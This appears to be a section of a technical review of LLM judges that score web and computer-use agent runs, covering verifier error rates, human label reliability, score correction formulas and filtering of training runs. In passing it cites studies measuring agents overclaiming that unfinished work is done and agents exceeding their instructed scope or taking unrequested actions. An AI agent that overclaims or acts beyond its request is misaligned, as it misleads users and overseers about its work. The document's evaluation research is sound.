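The verifier calculates its process score as

r_proc = Σ_(i∈A) earned points_i / Σ_(i∈A) maximum points_i

where A is the set of criteria that apply. The outcome score is a yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

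Suppose a user without a saved password asks an agent to put a pair of shoes in a shop's cart. The rubric gives four points for finding the shoes, two for choosing the right size and two for adding them to the cart. The agent finds the shoes and picks the right size, but the shop requires a login to add anything to the cart. If the agent clearly reports the obstacle, its process score is 8/8, because it could not have avoided the login. The outcome is still a failure, since the cart is empty. If the agent had also picked the wrong size, its process score would have been 6/8.

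Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success when comparing it with people's yes-or-no labels. A run can therefore pass on process but fail on outcome even when nothing blocks the agent. For example, a mistake that loses a tenth of the points leaves a process score of 0.9, but it may ruin the result for the user. When GPT-5 attempted WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, the verifier passed 63.5% of its runs on process and 39.9% on outcome.

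The outcome rules also depend on judgements about what users care about. They allow rounding $5.95 to $6 and usually allow booking a restaurant through a different platform from the one requested, but they do not allow an unrequested warranty. Another judge or group of annotators could reasonably choose different rules.

### Tests on 140 and 106 runs

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 runs on WebTailBench. Annotators managed by Browserbase, a company that sells browser infrastructure for agents, labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. Each table cell gives the result on the 140 runs, then the result on the 106, both using the outcome labels.

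| Judge | Model | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.24 / 0.12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 0.22 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.57 / 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 |

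The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa and the lowest false positive rate on both sets. The published rates imply that the 140 runs contain about 81 successes and 59 failures. The verifier accepted about one failure at most, but rejected around 26 successes. Because there are only about 59 failures, its actual false positive rate could still be several percent.

Rosset and colleagues also used these 140 runs to develop the verifier, through 32 experiments over three weeks, so its prompts may fit the peculiarities of those runs and labels. The second set is a better test of whether the results carry over, and on that set the false positive rate rose from 0.01 to 0.08.

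An 8% false positive rate matters more on the second set because only about 17 of its 106 runs succeeded. The verifier accepted about 12 successes and 7 failures, so its precision was about 0.61. This is roughly double WebJudge's precision with o4-mini, but it does not support the claim in Browserbase's *building verifiers for computer use agents* that an agent really has succeeded whenever the verifier reports success. If an agent succeeded 60% of the time, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.93.

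The size of the verifier's lead on the second set also depends on the measure. Its kappa is far higher than that of the WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 (0.58 against 0.36), but its balanced accuracy is only slightly higher (about 80% against 77%). On the 140 runs, balanced accuracy is about 83% for the verifier and 73% for the WebVoyager judge.

The labels for the second set may also favour the verifier, because the annotators finalised them after seeing its verdicts and reasoning. The verifier's kappa against the labels they gave beforehand was 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had considered successful. Rosset and colleagues do not report how the older judges compare with those earlier labels.

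Agreement on process was lower, with a kappa of 0.59 on the first set and 0.43 on the second. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 reached 0.40 on the second set, although its single verdict was not designed to measure process.

### Does the design matter more than the model?

When the older judges were given GPT-5.2, they accepted fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones, and WebJudge's kappa on the 140 runs fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its design and not only from a stronger model.

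They also ran their own design with older models on the 140 runs, which makes it possible to separate the two effects more fully.

| Design | Model | Kappa | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

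(The last row differs slightly from the earlier table because the verifier's results vary between runs.)

Kappa depended more on the judge's design than on its model. Changing the design while keeping GPT-4o raised kappa by 0.22, whereas changing the model within the WebVoyager design raised it by 0.12. But false positives depended much more on the model. With GPT-4o, the new design accepted 36% of failed runs, only nine percentage points fewer than the old one. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 lowered the false positive rate by about 35 points in either design. The verifier's most publicised result, its near-zero false positive rate, therefore comes mostly from GPT-5.2.

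A judge's strictness seems to come from the scoring rather than the rubric. When GPT-5.2 wrote the rubric and GPT-4o scored it, the false positive rate was still 34%. A better rubric did help o4-mini, whose false positive rate fell from 15% to about 7%.

Better evidence is only one part of the design, which also includes new rubrics, scoring without images, a side-effect pass and about 2,000 lines of prompts. Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage over the older judges to how it scores screenshots, but they do not report results with that part removed. The prompts also contain the rules that the in-house annotators followed, such as forgiving small details and crediting an alternative platform. WebJudge and the WebVoyager judge did not have these rules. Adding them to those judges' prompts would show how much of the gap comes from having the annotators' rules.

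A later paper, *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion about stronger models in older designs. It tested an agentic judge on the 284 hard runs from OSReward, the benchmark of human-labelled runs by Sun and colleagues. The two papers share a lead author. The table gives balanced accuracy with two Google models, of which Gemini 3.1 Pro is generally the more capable.

| Judge | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
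|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge, a checklist judge | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| OS-Themis, a judge of milestones | 63.2% | 61.1% |
| OSReward's single-call judge | 65.2% | 61.6% |
| VeriCUA | 68.3% | 69.2% |

A more capable model does not always make a better judge, since only VeriCUA improved with the larger model. But the right model can make up for a simple design. The same single-call judge reached 69.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, slightly more than VeriCUA reached with either Gemini model.

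On all 1,019 OSReward runs, VeriCUA's extra work barely improved accuracy. With Gemini 3 Flash, it judged 87.2% of the runs correctly, compared with 87.0% for the single-call judge, and its balanced accuracy was lower (86.3% against 88.2%). Similarly, giving the single-call judge more screenshots improved its accuracy on the hard runs but changed it only modestly on the full set. Careful evidence gathering therefore seems most useful for the minority of runs that a quick reading cannot settle.

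The comparison with CUAJudge and OS-Themis is less informative because Sun, Yu and colleagues simplified both. They reduced CUAJudge from four stages to one call and cut the number of images OS-Themis receives. Restoring OS-Themis's original limits raised its average balanced accuracy from 74.2% to 75.9%.

### A simpler judge with better results

*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement from a much simpler judge. The system generates tasks in 16 desktop applications, where agents can use both the screen and typed commands. The judge, GPT-5.4, selects successful runs for training by scoring each run from 0 to 1 and counting 0.75 or more as a success.

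The judge receives the instruction, a shortened record of the actions, the output of the agent's commands and up to 15 screenshots in order. For tasks that produce a file, the prompt tells the judge to trust command output and evidence from the exported file over the screen, because an open window may still show the old version. For other tasks, the last screenshot is the main evidence.

To test the judge, three annotators who did not know its scores labelled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs from each application, 960 in total. Of the 480 accepted runs, 475 were fully successful (99.0% precision) and five were partly successful. After weighting the results by how often the judge accepts runs in each application, Shi and colleagues found 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94.

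The reported false negative rate of 5.2% is the share of rejected runs that had succeeded (25 of 480). The judge accepted about 53% of all runs, which implies that it rejected about 4.5% of successful runs and accepted about 1.2% of failed ones.

With GPT-5.4, the Universal Verifier reached a kappa of 0.70 on its 140 runs, using dozens of calls for each. The same model did much better with a short prompt and a handful of screenshots. The model therefore does not explain the gap, most of which probably comes from the tasks, the evidence or the labels.

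The high success rates do not explain this either, because the false positive and false negative rates do not depend on them directly. The failures were also not all obvious, since annotators considered 406 of the 480 rejected runs partly successful and only 49 outright failures.

The controlled tasks are a more likely explanation. Each one stays within a single application and starts from a known file or profile. An agent first opens the application to check that the instruction is feasible and unambiguous, and revises or discards the task if necessary. Runs by Kimi K2.5 averaged about 23 steps with the guidance that Shi and colleagues used to collect training data, so 15 screenshots can cover most of a typical run. Clear instructions also make it easier for a judge and a person to agree. Even the experts in *AgentRewardBench* agreed with each other less often than this judge agreed with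 its annotators.

Access to command output may also help. Shi and colleagues do not test the judge without this evidence, but *VeriCUA* includes a comparable experiment on phone tasks. The judge accepted 57.6% of successful runs when it could inspect only the screen, and 87.9% when it could also inspect files and application data. It wrongly accepted three of the 41 failed runs in each case. Much of the improvement came from runs that the judge had left undecided when it could inspect only the screen, which were counted as rejections.

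This kind of evidence is rarely available on live websites. CUA-Universe does include Chrome, where all 30 accepted runs had succeeded, as had three of the 30 rejected runs. This result is encouraging for browser tasks, but the tests do not include tasks that span several live websites.

### Repeating the same judgement

A language model can give different verdicts on the same run because its output is usually partly random. To reduce this variation, the Universal Verifier can repeat its last three steps: the rescoring, the side-effect pass and the outcome verdict. It then takes the median process score and the majority outcome verdict.

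Every vote uses the same rubric and the same selection of screenshots, so a phantom criterion in the rubric or a missing decisive screenshot affects every vote. Rosset and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to the rubrics. With identical prompts, the verifier's kappa on the 140 runs ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, a difference of about five verdicts.

Variation of this size can make a useless change look like an improvement. Rosset and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 revise the verifier's prompts and code in a series of experiments. One change, which gave the rubric score to the step that decides the outcome, appeared to raise agreement substantially. A later repeat without further changes gave a kappa of 0.64, and they attributed the earlier result to luck. The differences between GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as the verifier's model (0.72, 0.68 and 0.70) are also too small to rank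 the models.

A judge's total score can stay stable while its individual verdicts change. In *VeriWeb* (2025), a benchmark of long web research tasks, each judge scored the same results eight times, and the total scores had a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) examined both total scores and individual verdicts, using 500 pairs of chatbot answers. Repeating the judgement moved the total score by about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual verdicts between win, tie and loss, even with the randomness setting at zero.

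Verdicts on agent runs are sometimes more consistent than this. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 incomplete runs eight times each, deciding whether the agent had admitted that the work was unfinished, left that out or claimed to have finished. All eight verdicts matched on 91.1% of the runs, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. This question is narrower than whether a long web task succeeded, so judges may not be as consistent when scoring those tasks.

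Voting may add little because it cannot correct errors that a judge repeats. *VeriCUA* reports that a single-call judge scored 82.2% of the OSReward runs correctly when used once and 83.5% when used ten times. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds the same limit for individual rubric items.

*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of LLM judges for ordinary text, found that turning off a judge's randomness made its ratings repeatable but less accurate. A majority vote of three ratings was more accurate on average than a single rating.

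Giving a judge new evidence can help more than adding another vote. On a set of difficult phone runs, combining three passes over stored data and the structure of the screen improved VeriCUA only modestly. Adding a pass over images raised agreement with the benchmark's checker to 87%, and the benefit remained when the number of passes was held constant.

### What each verdict costs

With one vote, the Universal Verifier needs up to

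M + S + 8

model calls, where M is the number of screenshots in the run and S is the number of different screenshots it selects. Rosset and colleagues give the example of a run with 47 screenshots, three criteria and ten selected screenshots, which took 65 calls. WebJudge would need about 49. Using three votes adds only six calls to the 65, because the verifier does not repeat the work on individual screenshots. A smaller model can also do the relevance scoring, and many of the calls can run at the same time.

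For an 80-screenshot Odysseys run with six criteria and five screenshots per criterion, the formula gives at most 118 calls. Those calls would examine individual screenshots about 110 times, whereas the Odysseys judge sends nearly 500 images in six calls. The Universal Verifier therefore makes many more calls but may process fewer images. Rosset and colleagues do not give a dollar price.

VeriCUA used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens (units of text or image data) for each OSReward run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. Sun and colleagues instead trained two small judges, called OS-Shepherd, on about 100,000 judgements. On the hard OSReward runs, these were nearly as accurate as the best commercial models and cost between a thirtieth and a sixtieth as much.

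## How far can the human labels behind these results be trusted?

The preceding sections count a scorer's verdict as an error whenever it differs from the human label. But people miss details in long records too, and when a human label is wrong, a correct verdict is counted as an error. Careful reviewers can also disagree about whether a result is good enough.

### How often annotators agree

*AgentRewardBench* reports that annotators agreed on 89.3% of the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs, the only runs a second annotator reviewed. The experts judged 42.3% of that agent's WebArena runs successful. If both annotators accepted about that share, the kappa would be about 0.78, which is good agreement. Nobody measured agreement on WorkArena++, whose tasks are longer.

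Agreement was lower on the Online-Mind2Web runs that Rosset and colleagues used to test their Universal Verifier. Two annotators managed by Browserbase first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict. They agreed on the outcome for 79.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.57, and less often on whether the agent had acted well. They could already see the verifier's unscored rubric, so their labels weren't fully independent of the verifier.

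Annotators can agree closely on long tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) studies long workflows across several applications. Its annotators marked every rubric item as pass or fail and cited the steps that supported each label. Two annotators labelled a 30% sample for each of three agents, and their kappas on full completion ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. But the shared rubric probably raised agreement, as with the Odysseys labels.

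| Source | Runs with more than one reviewer | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRewardBench* | one agent on WebArena | 89.3% | about 0.78 (estimated) |
| Wang and colleagues | 931 phone-agent runs | 88.4% | about 0.77 (estimated) |
| Dong and colleagues | 104 runs that checkers had failed | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| Rosset and colleagues, outcome | 103 Online-Mind2Web runs | 79.6–82.5% | 0.53–0.57 |
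| Rosset and colleagues, process | the same 103 runs | 68.9–72.8% | 0.36–0.45 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 30% samples for three agents | 89.2–98.6% | 0.77–0.88 |

The two language models had disagreed on most of the 104 runs from Dong and colleagues, so people might agree more often on ordinary runs. But most of those disagreements were about why the agent had failed. The models gave different verdicts on only about 11 of the 150 runs in the audit, so the sample may be easier to judge than the number of disagreements suggests. A majority vote settled the 15 runs on which the two human groups disagreed. With the groups split, the models' votes presumably decided those labels.

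Results can also depend on who labels the tasks. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, the judge agreed with human annotators on 89% of tasks overall, with a kappa of 0.77. For one annotator the kappa was 0.64, yet that same annotator had the highest agreement with the judge on individual rubric items.

### Thirty successes, re-examined

Rosset and colleagues also had one expert review 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* annotators had labelled successful, all from agents that had stopped within their step budget. The expert rejected 8 of them (27%). Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

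The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted runs that were really failures. A false positive rate is the share of failed runs that were accepted, which would be much lower here. The collection has 312 successes of this kind among its 1,302 runs. If 27% of them (about 83) were really failures and all the other labels were correct, the original annotators would have accepted 83 of 1,029 failed runs, or 8%.

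In the paper's one example, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot. It instead opened a listing for a spring mattress, whose picture was a phone screenshot. The original annotators' decision to label this run a success looks like an oversight. Other rejections may reflect different standards, because the expert applied the Universal Verifier project's outcome rules, which, for example, fail a run for an unrequested side effect. The expert also reviewed no runs that the annotators had labelled as failures, so the expert could not have found successful runs that were wrongly labelled as failures.

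If many of the runs labelled as successes actually failed, strict judges' scores are too low. In Subramanian's test on runs from this collection, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 50 of the 92 labelled successes, a recall of 54%. Suppose 27% of those 92 labels, about 25, were wrong, and the judge had correctly rejected all 25 runs. Its recall would then be 50 out of 67, or 75%. This is the most favourable case for the judge, but it shows how much a modest number of wrong labels can lower measured recall.

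### Did the annotators learn from the verifier or defer to it?

After judging each run, the Browserbase annotators saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and could revise their judgements. They changed 34 outcome judgements (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Of the 34 changes, 33 were towards the verifier's verdict.

One explanation is that the annotators missed real errors. One annotator described several such cases to Rosset and colleagues. In one, a user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met certain conditions. The agent set the right filters, which made the run look careful, but the results showed a cheaper car than the one it chose. In another, the agent found a list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Anyone can confirm these errors by checking the record again.

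Two of the annotator's other examples are less clear. One agent recommended UPS locations and listed services that such places normally offer, but no screenshot showed those services. Another chose a house cleaner without confirming that the cleaner offered weekly visits. In both cases the annotator adopted a stricter standard of evidence after reading the verifier's reasoning, but the answers may still have been correct.

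The other explanation is that people deferred to a confident, detailed verdict. The one-sided changes fit this explanation, but they also fit the first, because a verifier that rejects most runs rarely gives annotators a reason to change a label from failure to success. The published rates imply that in roughly 50 to 60 judgements the annotators had accepted a run that the verifier rejected, and they stood by about two-fifths of those, so they did not always defer.

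The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the two effects. Researchers could show some annotators a persuasive but false objection and count how many change their verdicts. They could also point annotators to the relevant screenshots without revealing the judge's verdict. The Porsche example makes it likely that at least some of the changes were genuine corrections, but labels collected after people have seen a judge's reasoning are weak evidence about that judge.

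### AgentHorizon's missing successes

The 850 candidate successes in *AgentHorizon* were recordings matched with their own instructions, so nearly all of them should have been successful. Reviewers nevertheless sent 462 of them to arbitration. They kept 135 and dropped the other 327, or 38% of all the candidates, because they could not resolve their concerns.

Some of the 38% of recordings that were excluded may have been correct but hard to confirm, since the reviewers had screenshots and action logs but not the full state of the applications. The exclusions should make the remaining 523 success labels more reliable. They also remove the runs that people found hardest to judge, so a judge's score on the benchmark is weak evidence of how well it would handle such runs.

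The reviewers kept all 850 swapped failures. Failures are easier to confirm than successes because one unmet requirement is enough, whereas confirming a success means checking that every requirement was met. The paper acknowledges that agreement between independent reviewers was not measured. Its comparison of original and re-examined labels shows whether the review process was consistent, but not whether two people working separately would reach the same verdict.

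### Careless review and real ambiguity

A reviewer who overlooked the cheaper Porsche in a screenshot will usually correct the label once someone points it out. But when the request is ambiguous, more evidence may not settle which label is right. The Browserbase annotators disagreed on 21 of 103 outcomes before they saw the verifier's reasoning and still disagreed on 18 afterwards. Much of their disagreement was therefore probably not due to missed evidence.

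When an agent meets a CAPTCHA, reports it clearly and stops, all reviewers can see what happened, but the label depends on the question they are asked. Under Rosset and colleagues' rules, the agent succeeds on process and fails on outcome. Dong and colleagues would call the task broken, and Jang and colleagues instruct their Odysseys judge to record a failure. Careful annotators who are asked only whether the agent "succeeded" can give opposite answers.

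Reviewers may also disagree about whether an agent can switch platforms. Suppose a user asks for a table through the booking service Resy, and the agent books the same restaurant at the same time through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues assume that the user mainly wants the table, so they count this as a success unless the user has said that the platform matters. Yet their list of agent errors includes silently switching platforms. *AgentHorizon* counts a misread constraint as a failure even if it does no outside harm, so its reviewers would probably reject the booking. A user with a Resy gift card would reject it too, but a reviewer couldn't learn about the card from the trajectory.

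Small unrequested actions, such as the agent adding the coolant sensor to the cart in the previous section, are also hard to classify. Rosset and colleagues treat this as a failed outcome and deduct part of the process score. *AgentRewardBench* has a separate question about side effects, so an annotator could mark the run as successful and flag the extra item. *AgentHorizon* counts an unrequested action as a failure if it creates cost, risk, exposure or cleanup, and reviewers could disagree about whether removing one item from a cart is enough cleanup to count.

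### What "as good as human agreement" means

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, based on its kappa of 0.58 and the annotators' 0.53 to 0.57. But its kappa was only 0.39 against the labels the annotators gave before seeing its reasoning, when the kappa between annotators was 0.57.

Raw agreement doesn't show this gap, because most of the runs had failed. Before the annotators saw its verdicts, the verifier matched the human label on 79% of runs, almost as often as two people agreed with each other (79.6%).

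Researchers sometimes describe agreement between people as a ceiling for a judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools and images, chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its judge partly because its score came close to an "inter-annotator ceiling" of 0.782. A simple model shows why this is not a true ceiling. If two annotators are each correct with probability a and make independent errors, they agree with probability

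a² + (1 − a)².

If two annotators agree on 80% of runs, each is correct on about 89% of them. A perfect judge would then agree with either annotator on about 89% of runs, more often than the annotators agree with each other. A judge that matches the 80% agreement between annotators can therefore still be improved.

A majority vote of three such annotators would be correct about 97% of the time, so a good judge would agree more often with the majority than with a single annotator. Comparing the judge's agreement with the majority to the agreement between two individuals therefore favours the judge. A fairer test compares each annotator with the majority of the others, and the judge with the same kind of majority.

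The model's main weakness is that it assumes errors are independent. If both annotators trust the Porsche filters and miss the cheaper car, they agree but are both wrong, and a judge that makes the same mistake will also appear reliable. If a judge agrees with annotators about as often as they agree with each other, that is good evidence that it could replace one of them without adding much disagreement. This agreement does not show that the judge or the annotators are correct, or that the judge's mistakes are as harmless as a person's.

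### Better labels

Written success criteria would resolve many disputes before annotation begins. They should cover blocked sites, substitutions, side effects and how much evidence an answer needs. Requiring annotators to cite the decisive steps, as *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* does, also makes a wrong label easier to find. However, written rules can produce high agreement simply because annotators are all applying one research team's view of success.

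Additional reviewers help most when they overlook different things. Because reviewing long runs in full is expensive, researchers could have a second person review the runs where an LLM judge disagrees with the first annotator. They would also need to review a random sample of runs where the two agree, since both may have made the same mistake.

Screenshots do not contain enough evidence to settle some disputes. The annotators for *AgentRewardBench* could open the test environment and the page's accessibility tree when a screenshot was not enough. On self-hosted sites, reviewers could also inspect the stored orders or messages. Live sites rarely allow this, so the run would have to record more evidence, such as a confirmation email.

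Even with good procedures, annotators will disagree on some runs, and how researchers resolve those disagreements can change the results. The published figures imply that, after seeing the verifier's reasoning, both Browserbase annotators accepted about 17 of 103 runs and disagreed on 18. The final labels also contain about 17 successes, so nearly all the disputed runs seem to have been labeled failures, which gives the agent a success rate of about 16%. Counting the disputed runs as successes would have raised it to about 34%.

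Dropping disputed runs is simple and does little harm when they are few. In *Hippo* (2026), two people checked whether 200 runs that WebArena's checkers had accepted were genuine successes. *Hippo* excludes five runs on which they disagreed and one inconclusive case, and reports that its judge agreed with the human labels on 183 of the remaining 194 (94.3%). Counting all six excluded runs as errors would lower this only to 91.5%. The effect of dropping disputed runs could be much larger in a sample like Browserbase's, where people disagreed on about a fifth of the runs.

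Keeping each annotator's labels lets readers see how often annotators agreed. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how agents handle risk, reports that annotators were unanimous on 165 items, reached a majority on 67 and tied on 11. It also reports dropping eight items, four because they had no clear user request and four because they had more than one defensible label.

In *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026), five expert annotators reviewed 100 runs to decide whether an agent had stayed within the limits its instructions set. They were unanimous on 68 runs, and the judge matched them on 67 of those. On the 32 disputed runs, it matched the majority only 24 times, or 75%. Reporting the two groups separately shows that the judge was much less reliable when the annotators disagreed, which the overall figure of 91% hides.

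## What do scoring errors do to benchmark rankings and to training?

Scoring errors distort the success rates that benchmarks publish. They also affect the next agent if developers train it on runs the scorer accepted.

### From the true success rate to the reported one

A reported success rate combines the true successes that the scorer accepts with the failures that it wrongly accepts. If π is the true success rate, r the scorer's recall and f its false positive rate, the reported rate is

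p = rπ + f(1 − π).

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 40% of its tasks, and two judges have the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on their set of 140 runs. The WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o has a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.45, so it reports

0.76 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.574, or about 57%.

The Universal Verifier has a recall of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 0.01, so it puts the agent's success rate at about 28%, which is 12 points too low. The other judge overstates the rate by 17 points.

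The formula can also be written as

p = f + (r − f)π.

With the WebVoyager judge, an agent that failed every task would score 45% and a perfect agent 76%, so all agents would score within a 31-point range. A true gap of ten points between two agents shrinks to 3.1 points with this judge and 6.7 with the Universal Verifier, because the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by r − f, the judge's pass rate on successes minus its pass rate on failures. The number of tasks needed to detect a gap grows with the square of this shrinkage, so the WebVoyager judge would need about ten times as many tasks as perfect scoring, and the Universal Verifier about twice as many.

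Execution-based checkers usually err by rejecting successful runs, which lowers scores. On OSWorld-Verified, the test scripts passed 55.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, but the human labels in *Agentic Reward Modeling* imply a success rate of about 66%.

### When errors change the order of agents

A scorer preserves the order of two agents, apart from chance, if r is greater than f and each rate is the same for both agents. If the rates differ between agents, the order can change.

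The human labels in *Agentic Reward Modeling* show how much a judge's error rates can differ between agents. The same judge, which reads a run's actions and its last 15 screenshots, scored OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent. The false positive rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The last column is the score each agent would get if its true success rate were 40% and the error rates stayed the same.

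| Agent | Recall | False positive rate | Score at a true rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 51% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.11 | 37% |

Two equally successful agents would appear about 13 points apart. To match Claude's score, UI-TARS would need a true success rate of about 60%. The judge accepts a larger share of Claude's successes and of its failures, and both raise its score. A stronger agent's failures may look more like finished work. Unequal errors like these could also explain why rankings changed with the scorer in *AgentRewardBench* and on Odysseys.

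### Correcting a score

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true success rate:

π = (p − f) / (r − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to LLM judges. People label a calibration sample, and researchers estimate r and f from it and put the estimates into the formula. For the WebVoyager judge, (0.574 − 0.45) / 0.31 gives 0.40, the true rate.

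Dividing by a small r − f magnifies errors in the estimates. If the calibration sample had given a false positive rate of 0.40 instead of 0.45, the corrected score would be 48%. The 140 runs include only about 59 failures, so an error of that size could easily occur by chance.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, prediction-powered inference, which does not estimate r and f separately. If the judge accepts 17 more runs than people do in a random sample of 100, researchers subtract 17 points from its overall score. If the true rate is 40%, people label 100 runs, and the judge alone scores another 1,000, the paper's variance formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 12 points with the WebVoyager judge and 7 with the Universal Verifier. The 100 human labels alone give a margin of about 10 points, so adding the WebVoyager judge makes the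 estimate less precise.

Both methods can also fail if the labelled runs differ from the runs that need correcting. Sun and colleagues tested a single-call judge in several environments. Measured against the benchmarks' own checkers, its false positive rate was 15.4% on AndroidWorld and 27.9% on OSWorld. The published figures imply that the judge accepted about 49% of the OSWorld runs, while the checkers accepted 44%. Correcting the 49% with the AndroidWorld error rates would give 62%, which is much further from 44%.

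Using one calibration sample for several models requires less human labelling, but it assumes that the judge makes the same errors on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison corrected this way can favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence, and gives a real example from a multiple-choice benchmark. It is safer to label a random sample of each agent's runs on the benchmark in question. Even then, the correction can only estimate the success rate that human labels would give, including any mistakes in them.

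### Three benchmarks rescored

Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to rescore runs by the agents Fara-7B and GPT-5 on three benchmarks. The table compares the success rates from each benchmark's own judge with the verifier's outcome scores.

| Benchmark | Fara-7B, own judge | Fara-7B, rescored | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% | 90.6% | 71.0% |
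| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% | 62.5% | 39.9% |

Every score fell, but GPT-5 stayed ahead on all three benchmarks. Its lead grew from 16 to 33 points on WebVoyager and shrank from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench.

The verifier is also a judge and misses many successes, so the rescored figures are not the true success rates. Correcting Fara-7B's 37.9% on WebVoyager for the verifier's error rates on the 140 runs, which were also by Fara-7B, gives about 55%. By this estimate, WebVoyager's judge overstated the agent's success rate by about 20 points and the verifier understated it by about 17.

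The same correction gives GPT-5 an impossible 104% on WebVoyager. With a recall of 0.68 and a false positive rate of 0.01, a perfect agent would score only 68%, but GPT-5 scored 71.0%. The verifier's recall was therefore almost certainly higher on GPT-5's runs than on the 140 runs, so the error rates for Fara-7B do not apply to GPT-5.

The benchmarks' own judges also seem to have different error rates for the two agents. The Online-Mind2Web judge accepted 23% of the Fara-7B runs that the verifier rejected, and 49% of the GPT-5 runs that it rejected. The verifier probably rejected some successful runs. These runs should make up a larger share of GPT-5's rejected runs than of Fara-7B's, because GPT-5 succeeds more often, so the real difference in the judge's error rates may be smaller.

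### Choosing runs for an agent to imitate

To fine-tune a model on filtered runs, developers collect many runs, keep those a scorer accepts, and train the model to imitate them. The share of failures among the accepted runs is one minus the scorer's precision.

Suppose developers collect 1,000 runs, of which 400 succeeded.

| Judge | Successes kept | Failures kept | Share of failures in the training data |
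|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 | 60% |
| WebVoyager | 304 | 270 | 47% |
| Universal Verifier | 272 | 6 | 2% |

The Universal Verifier accepts 32 fewer successful runs than the WebVoyager judge, but also 264 fewer failed ones. If only 10% of the runs had succeeded, as can happen on hard tasks, 84% of the runs the WebVoyager judge accepts would be failures, compared with 12% for the Universal Verifier.

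False negatives waste successful runs, which are expensive to collect when tasks are long. They can also bias the training data if the scorer tends to reject successful runs of one kind, such as those that take an unusual route.

Filtering the training runs has helped in several experiments. When Lù and Reddy trained a small web agent only on the runs that their judge accepted, it succeeded on 41.5% of 381 WebArena tasks. Training on all the runs gave 37.0%. In *BrowserForge* (2026), a web agent trained on raw runs succeeded on 24.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 31.0% after filtering by rules and a judge. Rewriting the agent's reasoning in a consistent style raised the success rate further, to 33.3%.

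The benefit of filtering may depend on task difficulty. On a set of command-line tasks in *Terminal-Universe* (2026), training on all runs gave a score of 56.0%, and training on only the accepted runs gave 56.4%. On a harder set, filtering raised the score from 53.2% to 55.4% with half the data. These differences are only suggestive because they are no larger than the reported spread of the scores, two to three points.

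A strict scorer can remove good examples from an agent's training data. *Terminal-World* (2026) reports that filtering out failed runs made the trained agent worse. To find out why, the researchers had four language models review 300 runs that had failed the programmed check. By majority vote, the models judged that 67.7% of these runs had completed the task. People did not check these verdicts, but if most are right, the filter was removing many good examples.

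*Interlock* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the quality of the judge matters. Two judges based on the same model filtered the same runs with the same rubrics and acceptance rule. One read a text description of the files before and after each run, while the other could also write and run programs to inspect them. With equal amounts of training, the agent trained on the second judge's selection did better on all four measures. The second judge produced only 11% more output.

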